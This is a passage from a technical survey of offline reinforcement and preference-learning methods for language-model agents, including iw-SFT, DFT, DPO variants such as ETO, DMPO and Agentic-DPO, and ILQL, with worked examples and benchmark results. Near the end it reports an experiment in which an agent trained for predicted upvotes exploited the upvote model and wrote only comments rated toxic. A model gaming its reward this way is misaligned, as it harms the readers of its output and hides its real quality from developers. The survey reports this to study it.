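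In the failing-test example, the filtered clone chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.545, 0.436 and 0.018. Using it as $q$ gives the recorded successes weights of 0.91, 1.45 and 0.18. A model trained on the reweighted successes succeeds 67% of the time, the same rate it would reach by training on the successes in a new set of recordings made by the clone. Repeating the reweighting moves the success rate towards 80% without any new trials. Qin and Springenberg argue that the method recovers information from the discarded failures. That information comes from $\pi_\beta$, the probability of each action before filtering, so the learner must know or be able to estimate the behaviour policy. The ratio $q/\pi_\beta$ also becomes extreme over long trajectories, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth it.

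Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated solutions to hard problems. They had no access to the model that wrote the solutions, so they used the Qwen model from before this training in place of $\pi_\beta$. The weight then measures how much more likely a solution has become since training began, and the reward affects training only through the choice of solutions. The method still scored higher than plain fine-tuning on the same data, with 66.7% against 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (a difference of three problems out of 30) and 64.1% against 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH500 the two were nearly level, at 94.8% and 94.4%.

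Qin and Springenberg also tested the method on simulated robots, where every trajectory has a recorded return and a policy cloned from all the data can estimate $\pi_\beta$. On expert data, the method matched cloning the best tenth of the trajectories. On mixed-quality data, it scored 40.9, 85.0 and 75.8 on three robots, while conservative Q-learning scored 45.5, 95.0 and 77.2. This fits the theory that learned values help most when the demonstrators varied in skill.

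### Weighting by the model's own confidence

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) looks similar to iw-SFT in code but uses no reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, begin by rewriting the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as if the model had sampled its own answers. For an instruction $x$ with the recorded answer $y^*$, it is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(z)}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right],$$

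where $z$ is a sampled answer and $r(z)$ is 1 if it matches $y^*$ exactly and 0 otherwise. This looks like reinforcement learning with $r$ as the reward, multiplied by a factor $1/\pi_\theta$ that is enormous for answers the model finds unlikely. *GFT* (2026) reads supervised fine-tuning the same way, as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame the factor for unstable training and poor generalisation, and cancel it by multiplying the loss for each token by the token's current probability:

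$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)\big)\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x).$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the probability as a constant when it computes the gradient. DFT therefore maximises the probability of each recorded token instead of its logarithm. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient that raises its score in the network's output layer is $1-p$ in ordinary fine-tuning and $p(1-p)$ in DFT, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$ the gradients are 0.99 and 0.0099, so tokens with low probability have almost no effect on training under DFT.

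The rewriting is exact, but it does not prove that the factor is harmful, so the case for DFT depends on experiments. Actual fine-tuning never samples answers, and in the formula the large factor exactly offsets how rarely the model would produce $y^*$.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) expresses both methods as per-token weights, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for iw-SFT and $\pi_\theta$ for DFT. Without the denominator, DFT strengthens whatever is most common in the data. In the failing-test example, if each action is one token, DFT on all the recordings maximises $0.6\,\pi(A) + 0.3\,\pi(B) + 0.1\,\pi(C)$. The best solution is to always choose A, which succeeds 50% of the time, less often than a plain copy of the recordings. Filtering first doesn't help, because A also accounts for most of the successes. iw-SFT with the correct $\pi_\beta$ instead strengthens whatever succeeds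 most often.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and also ran iw-SFT. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model (% correct) | Untrained | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
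| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers gave 24.0% with cloning, 31.9% with iw-SFT and 35.4% with DFT. The online algorithm GRPO reached 32.0%. Some of DFT's lead may come from sampling the test answers at full randomness. An objective that concentrates probability on common tokens reduces random slips, and a developer can get part of that effect from any model by sampling less randomly.

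DFT failed where the model had to learn something new. On factual queries from Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces outputs the model already considers likely and may work poorly on hard or unfamiliar examples. An agent's training data contain many such examples, including the syntax of tools it has never used and recoveries from errors that it would be unlikely to produce itself. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* later added a constraint that keeps the trained model close to the base model, to stabilise this kind of weighting.

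### Asking for success

A developer can give the model the outcome as an input instead of weighting trajectories by it. The Decision Transformer (2021), a network for games and simulated robots, learned to predict each action from the history and the return still to come. At test time, the user specifies a high return, and the network produces actions that were associated with high returns in the data.

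With success and failure as the only outcomes, a perfectly trained model conditioned on the word "success" follows $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)/V(s)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the same policy as the filtered clone, so it succeeds 62.4% of the time in the failing-test example. Any advantage over filtering must come from training on the failures as well, which can improve the model's general skills through its shared parameters. The failure label separates the mistakes in those recordings from what the model does when conditioned on "success".

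In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on agents that solve mathematics problems with a calculator. GPT-3.5 produced the trajectories. Each instruction ended with a request for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded, or an incorrect one if it had failed. After training, the agent received only requests for correct solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 2 models from 2023 on four sets of problems. The last two columns are for models whose training data included 10,000 failures.

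| Model and successes | Successes only | Failures added without labels | Failures added with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

With few successes and the smaller model, most of the gain came from having more of the teacher's text to copy, and the labels added 1.2 to 2.5 points. With 5,000 successes and the larger model, adding unlabelled failures made results worse, but labelling them gave a gain of half a point over successes alone. The benefit of copying failures shrinks as base models improve, so it may be smaller for current agents.

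The wording of the labels made no difference. Two random strings worked as well as the words for correct and incorrect, and so did swapping the two words. The labels only need to distinguish the two groups. The quality of the failures mattered much more. With 5,000 successes, the 7B model reached 67.4% accuracy when the failures came from GPT-3.5, but only 58.0% when they came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, which is worse than the 64.2% it reached with no failures.

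Conditioning on a numeric return instead of a label can lead a model to choose risky actions. Suppose one action always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A model conditioned on a return of 1 picks the second action, because only that action ever produced a return of 1.

Conditioning also cannot, in general, stitch together steps from different recordings. Suppose that when customers wanted a refund but had no order number, agents who searched by email always went on to offer store credit, which failed, while agents who asked the customer to look for the number succeeded 30% of the time. Every recorded success then began with asking, so an agent conditioned on success also asks and succeeds 30% of the time. Searching by email and then issuing the refund would have worked every time, but no recording contains both steps. Q-learning finds this combination if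 it treats all visits to the order page as the same situation.

Advantage weighting falls in between. If the weights use raw outcomes, the email search is worth 0, as it is with conditioning. If a value network pools the outcomes of visits to the order page, and half of those visits ended in a refund, the search is worth 0.5, which is more than asking is worth.

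## Training against failed trajectories and wrong actions

Filtering and positive weights teach a model which actions to take, but only indirectly which to avoid. Preference methods use failures directly, training on pairs to raise the probability of a better action or trajectory relative to a worse one. The usual loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO), designed in 2023 for ranking single answers. It is harder to apply to agents because a failed trajectory contains many good steps and individual steps rarely have labels.

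### The loss on one pair

For a situation $s$ with a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually one trained to imitate the demonstrations. The two logarithms measure how much more likely the preferred and rejected actions have each become since then. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the scaled difference between the logarithms into the predicted probability that $a^+$ is the better action. The coefficient $\beta$ plays the same role as the temperature in advantage weighting and is unrelated to the subscript in $\pi_\beta$.

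In the failing-test example, suppose a pair ranks rerunning the test (B) above editing right away (A), and the reference gives B a probability of 0.3 and A a probability of 0.6. At the start both ratios are 1, so the predicted probability that B is preferred is 0.5. If training swaps the two actions' probabilities, the difference of the logarithms is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the prediction rises to 0.67. Each update pushes $\log\pi_\theta(a^+)$ up and $\log\pi_\theta(a^-)$ down with the same strength, $\beta$ times one minus the prediction, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates.

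Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, set out where the loss comes from. The policy that best trades reward against divergence from the reference is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z(s)$, the same exponential form as before. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

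The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, gives the probability that $a^+$ is preferred to $a^-$ as $\sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$. Both actions share the situation $s$, so the unknown $Z(s)$ cancels in the difference and there is no need to train a critic.

Failures add information that successes lack. Suppose each pair in the example consists of one recorded success and one recorded failure. A accounts for more successes than B (30 against 24 per hundred recordings) but also far more failures (30 against 6), so B is the successful action in 80% of the pairs that contain both. A policy that fits these pairs exactly multiplies each action's reference probability by its odds of success, raised to the power $1/\beta$. It succeeds 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 77% with $\beta = 0.5$. Exponential weights on the same raw outcomes never raised the success rate above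 the filtered clone's 62.4%.

The calculation relies on each action appearing in many pairs. An action recorded only once, in a trajectory that succeeded by luck, is preferred in every pair that includes it, and the loss keeps falling as its probability approaches 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. Almost every message in an agent dataset occurs only once, so in practice a low learning rate and a short training run limit the change in the policy more than $\beta$ does.

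### Whole trajectories as pairs

The same loss can compare whole trajectories. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of its steps' log-probabilities, and the environment's responses cancel in the ratios because they are equally likely under the model and the reference. Pairing trajectories requires only their outcomes, which many datasets contain. However, the loss lowers the probability of every step in the losing trajectory, including the sound steps, which Slinko and colleagues found to be the majority.

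Comparing two actions that follow the same history can pinpoint a mistake, but this requires knowing which action was better. Lv and colleagues point out that the failing step is hard to identify in changes to whole code repositories because outcomes are sparse and dependencies are long-range.

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced training on trajectory pairs for language-model agents, a method they called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert trajectories by behavioural cloning, then had the resulting model attempt every training task once. They paired each attempt with the expert's trajectory for the same task, marked whichever earned the higher reward as preferred, and discarded ties. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

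| Average reward (out of 100) | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning, with the clone's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments. Its new tasks change something essential, such as which substance to boil (lead instead of water). ETO gained 12 points on these tasks, compared with one point from adding successful trajectories. The ETO agent also reached higher scores in fewer steps in ScienceWorld.

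Repeated rounds of ETO did not keep improving the agent. In WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance rose for two rounds and then declined. In ALFWorld, the agent was worse than the original clone after the second and third rounds. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because each round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories. ETO also needed a competent starting point. In WebShop, it lowered the untrained Llama model's reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Filtered cloning raised that model's reward to 48.4, and applying ETO afterward raised it to 51.2.

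Song and colleagues got poor results from comparing single actions. They let the agent choose one action after the expert's first steps and judged it by the final reward. With the same settings as for trajectories, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a higher $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, still no better than cloning. They suspect that the final reward is too inaccurate a measure of a single action.

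### Correcting for length and grouping the steps

Shi and colleagues object that the DPO derivation does not fit tasks with several turns. $Z(s)$ cancels when two actions share a situation, but two trajectories pass through different situations. Their variant, DMPO, constrains how often the agent visits each pair of situation and action, instead of constraining its choices in each situation. That makes $Z$ a single constant. It still appears once per step, so trajectories of unequal length leave a remainder, which dividing by a length factor removes. In the resulting loss, step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps (counting from 0) has the weight

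$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The weight is 1 for the first step and decreases with each later step. In a five-step trajectory with $\gamma = 0.9$, the last step has 16% of the first step's weight. The discount also determines how much a trajectory's length affects its total weight. With $\gamma$ close to 1, a twenty-step trajectory has 3.5 times the total weight of a five-step one, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it has only 9% more.

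DMPO helped most when losing trajectories were long and degenerate. Cloned agents often repeated an action or wrote meaningless text, and ordinary DPO got rapidly worse as these trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's performance held steady. Once Shi and colleagues had removed the degenerate trajectories, DMPO scored 0.701 in WebShop against 0.698 for ETO, and 0.617 against 0.611 on new ScienceWorld tasks. Its lead was larger on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, at 0.724 against 0.685. Removing the degenerate trajectories had a larger effect than changing the loss, raising DMPO's own scores by 5.2% in WebShop and 11.3% in ScienceWorld. DMPO's heavier weighting of early steps also suits only some failures. If an agent investigates a bug well and then gets the last edit wrong, most of the penalty falls on its good steps.

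*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of actions that make up a subtask, such as fetching an apple from the fridge. Its method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, uses GPT-4o to divide each expert trajectory into subtasks. A behavior-cloned model writes an alternative sequence of actions from the start of each subtask, with the same length as the expert's. The cloned model then finishes the task five times from the end of each sequence, and the average reward estimates how good that sequence was.

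Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. When the rate is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of most single actions. A whole subtask usually has a larger effect, which five attempts are more likely to detect. Training combines a cloning loss with preference losses on trajectories, steps and groups. It begins with pairs of short groups whose estimated rewards differ widely, and later adds pairs with longer groups and closer rewards.

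With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score over ALFWorld, WebShop and a database task was 60.9 for cloning, 63.5 for ETO, 63.8 for IPR (a step-level method from 2024) and 67.3 for the full method. Cutting trajectories into fixed groups of three steps gave 66.3, so the subtasks need not be exact. The easy-to-hard order accounted for about 2.5 points, and removing the group loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other preference losses. Training is entirely offline after one round of exploration, but that round requires an environment that can resume from the middle of a task.

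### Using the model's own next action as the negative

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid the environment altogether. Their method needs expert trajectories and the model being trained, and no rewards. It starts by cloning the expert trajectories and freezing a copy as the reference. Then, in each of five rounds, it goes through three operations:

1. At each expert state in the round's data, the current model writes four possible next actions, which nobody executes.
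2. The method discards actions that it cannot parse and those equivalent to the expert's, meaning the same tool with the same arguments. Of the rest, the one the model finds most probable becomes the negative. If none remains, the method skips that state for the round.
3. The model trains on the preference loss, with the expert's action as the winner, plus the cloning loss with a weight of 0.5. The authors call this extra cloning term an anchor.

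The preference coefficient is 0.008 divided by the square root of the longer action's token count, which keeps long actions from dominating.

A tool call combines a decision with a format, and the preference loss does not separate the two. Chen and Yuille therefore present each pair in several formats. They change the call's syntax, rename the tools, or do both, applying the same changes to the winner and the loser. For instance, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` in both the action and the list of available tools. They also insert a wrong tool call and its error message into some histories, so the expert's next action becomes an example of recovery.

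They tested three Qwen3.5 models on three benchmarks. StableToolBench tests calls to software tools. In τ-bench retail, the agent serves simulated shop customers, and in Mind2Web, it predicts the next action on recorded web pages. The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter model over three seeds. DFT weights tokens by the model's confidence, and GRPO trains online.

| Training (% correct) | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
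|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 16.5 ± 1.8 | 35.2 |
| Cloning | 78.5 | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 45.6 |
| Cloning with reformatted copies | 92.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 93.0 | 33.0 ± 3.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 64.4 |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the success rate of cloning and matched online reinforcement learning within the margin of error. ETO's result varied too much between seeds for its average to be very informative. With the two smaller models it clearly beat cloning, at 28.5% against 18.0% and 32.6% against 20.4%.

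The absolute τ-bench scores warrant some caution because Chen and Yuille trained on trajectories released for the retail tasks and tested on the released tasks, without describing a split between them. They did this for every method, so it affects the comparison between methods less than the absolute scores. A test on unfamiliar tools gave smaller gains. After training on a separate collection of tool calls, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% on the live part of the function-calling benchmark BFCL, compared with 56.1% before training and 51.5% after cloning.

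A training step took 1.6 times as long as a cloning step because the model processes two actions instead of one. A GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because it waits for new conversations with the simulated customer. Sampling more than two to four actions per state added little benefit. The largest model reached its best StableToolBench score after one round.

### How much of the gain comes from the negatives

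Reformatting accounts for less than half of Agentic-DPO's improvement over cloning on τ-bench. It contributed 2.1 of the 19.7 points gained by the 9-billion-parameter model, and a quarter to a third of the gain for the smaller models.

The results on StableToolBench were the opposite. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.1% with plain cloning, 83.4% with reformatting alone, 88.0% with the negatives and anchor but no reformatting, and 90.9% with all three. Either addition achieves most of the gain by itself, so both probably correct the same weakness, such as errors in the call format. Reformatting also protects against changes in wording. When Chen and Yuille altered the tool names, prompts and descriptions, the full method lost 5.4 points and the version without reformatting lost 11.4. The benefit of reformatting alone under these changes is less certain, because the main comparison reports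 a score of 81.1% but a breakdown by type of change reports about 61%, with large differences between seeds.

| StableToolBench (% correct) | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning with reformatted copies | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |
| Without the initial cloning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the anchor | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Without reformatting | 88.0 | 74.4 |

Without the initial cloning, the models never wrote an action that the parser accepted. Models that started from a clone of the reformatted data and then trained on the preference loss alone scored about ten points worse than that clone. Training on the negatives helped only when cloning continued alongside it.

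Chen and Yuille's own analysis makes the effect of the negatives look surprisingly large. Write $q$ for the expert's distribution over actions, and suppose the negatives are ordinary samples from the reference. At the start of preference training, the gradient with respect to the scores the network gives each action is then

$$\left(\lambda + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\right)(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - q),$$

where $\lambda$ belongs to the anchor and $\beta/2$ to the preference loss. Both terms push in the same direction, towards the expert. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, the preference loss supplies less than 1% of the push, even before the division for length. The analysis treats a whole action as one choice and describes only the first update, so the balance in a real run may differ. But part of the gain could come from the extra cloning during the five rounds. The ablations contain no run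 that continues cloning for as long without negatives. DFT, which uses no negatives, already covers more than half the distance from cloning to Agentic-DPO on τ-bench.

### When the demonstrator is wrong

Agentic-DPO does not check whether the expert's action was better than the model's. In the failing-test example, the demonstrators usually choose A, although B works better. If the clone reproduces their choices exactly, at least one of its four samples is B in 76% of the recordings where the demonstrator chose A, and B becomes the negative. A becomes the negative in 97% of the recordings where the demonstrator chose B, but these recordings are half as common. In a hundred recordings, B is preferred in 30 comparisons and rejected in 46, so the preference loss lowers the probability of the best action. Reinstalling the packages (C), the worst action, is preferred in 10 and rejected in only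 7, because it is seldom the likeliest alternative.

Keeping only successful recordings does not solve the problem, because A is still the more common choice in those recordings and wins 54% of its comparisons with B. Ordering the pairs by outcome solves it, because B then wins 80% of the comparisons. ETO orders its pairs this way, so it can learn to outperform its demonstrators, while Agentic-DPO can only learn to imitate them more accurately.

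The assumption is reasonable when a strong expert teaches a much weaker model, as in these benchmarks. It becomes doubtful as the model approaches the expert's level, or when the demonstrations are everyday logs from employees of mixed ability. Even a perfect expert shows only one of several good ways to do a task. *PACT* (2026) notes that fixed expert trajectories can over-constrain a model when several sequences of tool calls are valid. A preference loss penalises the alternatives, while cloning only fails to reinforce them. For example, if an agent reads two files in the opposite order from the expert, Agentic-DPO's equivalence test treats this as a different action, so a harmless choice can become a negative example.

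Mind2Web cannot expose this weakness because it counts a step as correct when it matches the recorded one. τ-bench scores whether the agent completed the customer's request, so it can expose the weakness.

### Which negatives teach most

One remedy is to test an alternative action before training the agent to prefer it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, start from failed trajectories of an 8-billion-parameter research agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five other actions and scores them along with the agent's own. Where the agent's action scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent itself continues from the alternative. If it succeeds, the alternative becomes the preferred action for training and the original becomes the rejected one. The check also ensures that the agent can make use of the better action. A single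 success can still be luck, since an alternative that leads to success only half the time has an even chance of passing the check.

On 103 text questions from the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, the cloned agent scored 35.9%, ETO 38.9% and IPR 44.6%. Training on 671 verified pairs gave 49.5%. Verification mattered more than quantity, since 4,126 pairs that relied on the scores alone gave only 43.6%. Verifying without the scores as a first filter gave 48.5% and needed almost three times as many pairs. When the team repeated the training on fresh failures, ETO fell below the cloned agent on the easiest questions by the third round, the same decline Song and colleagues had seen.

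Li and colleagues also varied who supplied the winning and losing actions.

| Preferred action | Rejected action | GAIA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's success | Agent's failure | 49.5 |
| Expert's success | Expert's failure | 46.6 |
| Agent's success | Agent's failure | 42.7 |

They conclude that an agent learns most from its own mistakes. But changing the source of the losing action made a difference of only about three questions, which could be due to chance. Replacing the expert's successes with the agent's own led to about seven fewer correct answers. The evidence that good winning actions matter is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence about losing actions.

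This verification needs an environment that can restart from any step. It used about 168 million tokens per round, not counting those used to sample the agent's trajectories, compared with 212 million for ETO, which samples complete expert trajectories. A developer with only a fixed log has to choose negatives without testing actions in an environment.

Research on mathematical reasoning suggests training against errors that look convincing. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write coherent solutions with wrong answers. They then paired these with correct solutions to further train three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The paper's scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

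| Model (% correct) | Before preference training | Ordinary wrong answers as negatives | Convincing wrong answers as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Ordinary negatives made every model worse, while convincing ones brought gains of about half a point or less. The harm from ordinary negatives is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that removing degenerate losers raised agents' scores. The benefit of convincing negatives is harder to carry over to agents, because a wrong final answer in mathematics proves that the solution contains an error, but nothing similar proves that a plausible action in the middle of an agent's task is wrong. The more plausible the action is, the more likely it is to be a good alternative to the expert's. Agentic-DPO selects such actions as negatives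 because it takes the most likely action that differs from the expert's.

Di and colleagues tested the effect of including correct answers among the negatives. They stopped requiring the generated solutions to be wrong and trained the original Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting pairs. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3% to 27.0%, a loss about five times as large as the gain from using negatives that were all wrong, which raised the average to 34.5%. For recorded agent data, this favours negatives with independent evidence against them, such as a tool call that returned an error or an action that repeatedly preceded failure in similar situations.

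## Learning the value of each token

A value function can provide evidence for or against an action by pooling the outcomes of many similar situations. In language models, this is easiest to do for single tokens, because one pass through a network can rate every possible next token.

The best-known method of this kind is implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. It learns token values from a fixed dataset and uses them to steer a behavior-cloned model as it generates text.

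### How ILQL works

ILQL first trains a model of the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ by ordinary cloning. A second network starts from the same pretrained weights and adds three new output layers, called heads. Two Q heads estimate the value of each possible next token, and a V head estimates the value of the text so far. A third network, a slowly updated copy of the second, provides steadier Q estimates for training the V head.

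For a recorded token $a_t$ that follows the text $h_t$, training moves the Q estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}).$$

Ordinary Q-learning would take a maximum over all next tokens here, including untried ones with inflated estimates. ILQL approximates a maximum over recorded tokens instead, by fitting $V$ with a lopsided squared loss:

$$L_\omega(u) = \begin{cases} \omega\,u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\omega)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } u = \hat{Q}(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t).$$

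$\hat{Q}$ is the lower of the copied network's two Q estimates, which adds some pessimism. The value of $V$ that minimises this loss is called an expectile. At $\omega = 0.5$, it is the average of the Q values. At $\omega = 0.9$, the loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so $V$ settles near the top of the recorded Q values.

In the failing-test example, treat each action as one token. The recordings choose A, B and C with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their Q values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. At $\omega = 0.9$, the upward pull from B balances the downward pull from A and C when

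$$0.9 \times 0.3\,(0.8 - V) = 0.1 \times \big[0.6\,(V - 0.5) + 0.1\,(V - 0.1)\big],$$

which gives $V \approx 0.73$. The average is 0.55 and the maximum 0.80. Setting $\omega$ to 0.7 gives 0.62, and 0.99 gives 0.79. An action that nobody recorded has no term in the equation, so an inflated estimate for it cannot raise $V$.

The same mechanism makes stitching possible. In the refund example, half the recorded visits to the order page ended in a refund, so averaging valued the email search that leads there at only 0.5. The expectile at $\omega = 0.9$ values the order page, and therefore the search, at 0.9, which is close to the full value of 1 for a refund.

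ILQL needs both $Q$ and $V$ because the outcome that follows an action depends partly on luck. In the failing-test example, 55% of the recorded outcomes are successes. Applying the expectile directly to those outcomes would give a $V$ of 0.92, although no action succeeds more than 80% of the time. Estimating $Q$ first averages out the luck that follows each action, unless the $Q$ heads memorise how each recording ended, in which case $V$ is still fitted to the raw outcomes.

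The loss also has a conservative term. A cloned model leaves a little probability on almost every token, and the Q heads have never seen results for most of them. ILQL therefore adds

$$-\alpha \log \frac{e^{Q(h_t,a_t)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h_t,a')}},$$

which is the cloning loss with Q values in place of the model's usual scores. It raises the estimate for the recorded token relative to all the others. Snell and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand, between 0.0001 and 1 depending on the task, and found that the exact value mattered little.

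When the agent writes, ILQL adds each token's scaled advantage to the cloned model's log-probabilities and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\log \pi(a \mid h) = \log \pi_\beta(a \mid h) + \frac{Q(h,a) - V(h)}{\lambda} + \text{constant}.$$

This is the same policy that exponential weighting is meant to produce, but here a developer can change the temperature $\lambda$ without retraining. $V(h)$ is the same for every token, so it matters only during training. However, ILQL keeps three networks in memory during training and two when the agent runs, and training took about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning.

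### Changing the reward while keeping the data

To test when this effort is worthwhile, Snell and colleagues used Visual Dialogue, a set of recorded conversations in which one speaker asks questions about an image and the other answers. The agent asks the questions and loses one point for each turn in which a separate model cannot yet identify the image from the conversation.

They then changed the reward but kept the same conversations. A second version of the reward subtracts two points whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no". A third also penalises uninformative answers such as "I can't tell". The questions people had asked were already close to ideal for the original reward but poor for the other two. The table gives average scores in 1,024 simulated conversations, where higher (less negative) is better.

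| Method | Original reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered cloning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

With the original reward, filtered cloning scored best, but the differences were within the margins of error of about 0.13. With the yes/no penalty, ILQL lost about half as many points as the clone. Filtered cloning achieved only 64% of ILQL's improvement, probably because even the best conversations, which the filter kept, contained some yes/no questions.

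The single-step method is ILQL with $\omega = 0.5$, so it learns how well the demonstrators' own behaviour turns out and improves on it once. It achieved 94% of ILQL's improvement with the yes/no penalty and 88% with the stricter one. Most of the benefit therefore came from using token values, and the approximate maximum added less.

The improvement was possible because people in the recordings had asked enough open questions for the agent to learn that these worked about as well as yes/no questions for identifying the image. The ILQL agent trained with the stricter penalty still scored −5.29 on the original reward, almost the same as the agent trained on that reward.

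The approximate maximum mattered more in a constructed test with the word-guessing game Wordle. Snell and colleagues mixed games so that the best ones began with the same moves as some very bad ones. The single-step method assigned these opening moves a lower value than a safer alternative because it averaged over everything that followed. ILQL correctly assigned them a higher value than the alternative.

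An experiment on four million Reddit comments shows how strongly such a method can optimize its reward. When rewarded for avoiding toxic language, ILQL wrote no comments that the toxicity filter flagged, while a model trained to imitate only the non-toxic comments still wrote some. When rewarded for upvotes, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 according to a model that predicts them, against 7.06 for filtered cloning. But every comment by the agent trained for upvotes scored −5 on the toxicity reward, which means the filter rated them all moderately toxic. The agent had probably settled on a narrow type of comment that the upvote model scored highly.

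### Sensitivity to tuning

An offline learner cannot try every setting in the real environment and keep the best, so it matters how much the results vary between settings. Snell and colleagues measured this with the yes/no penalty.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 1.11 |
| ILQL with whole messages as actions | −5.89 | 0.51 |
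| Single-step values | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| ILQL values, exponential weights in training | −5.96 | 2.82 |
| Decision Transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Conservative Q-learning on tokens | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtered cloning | −7.48 | 0.72 |

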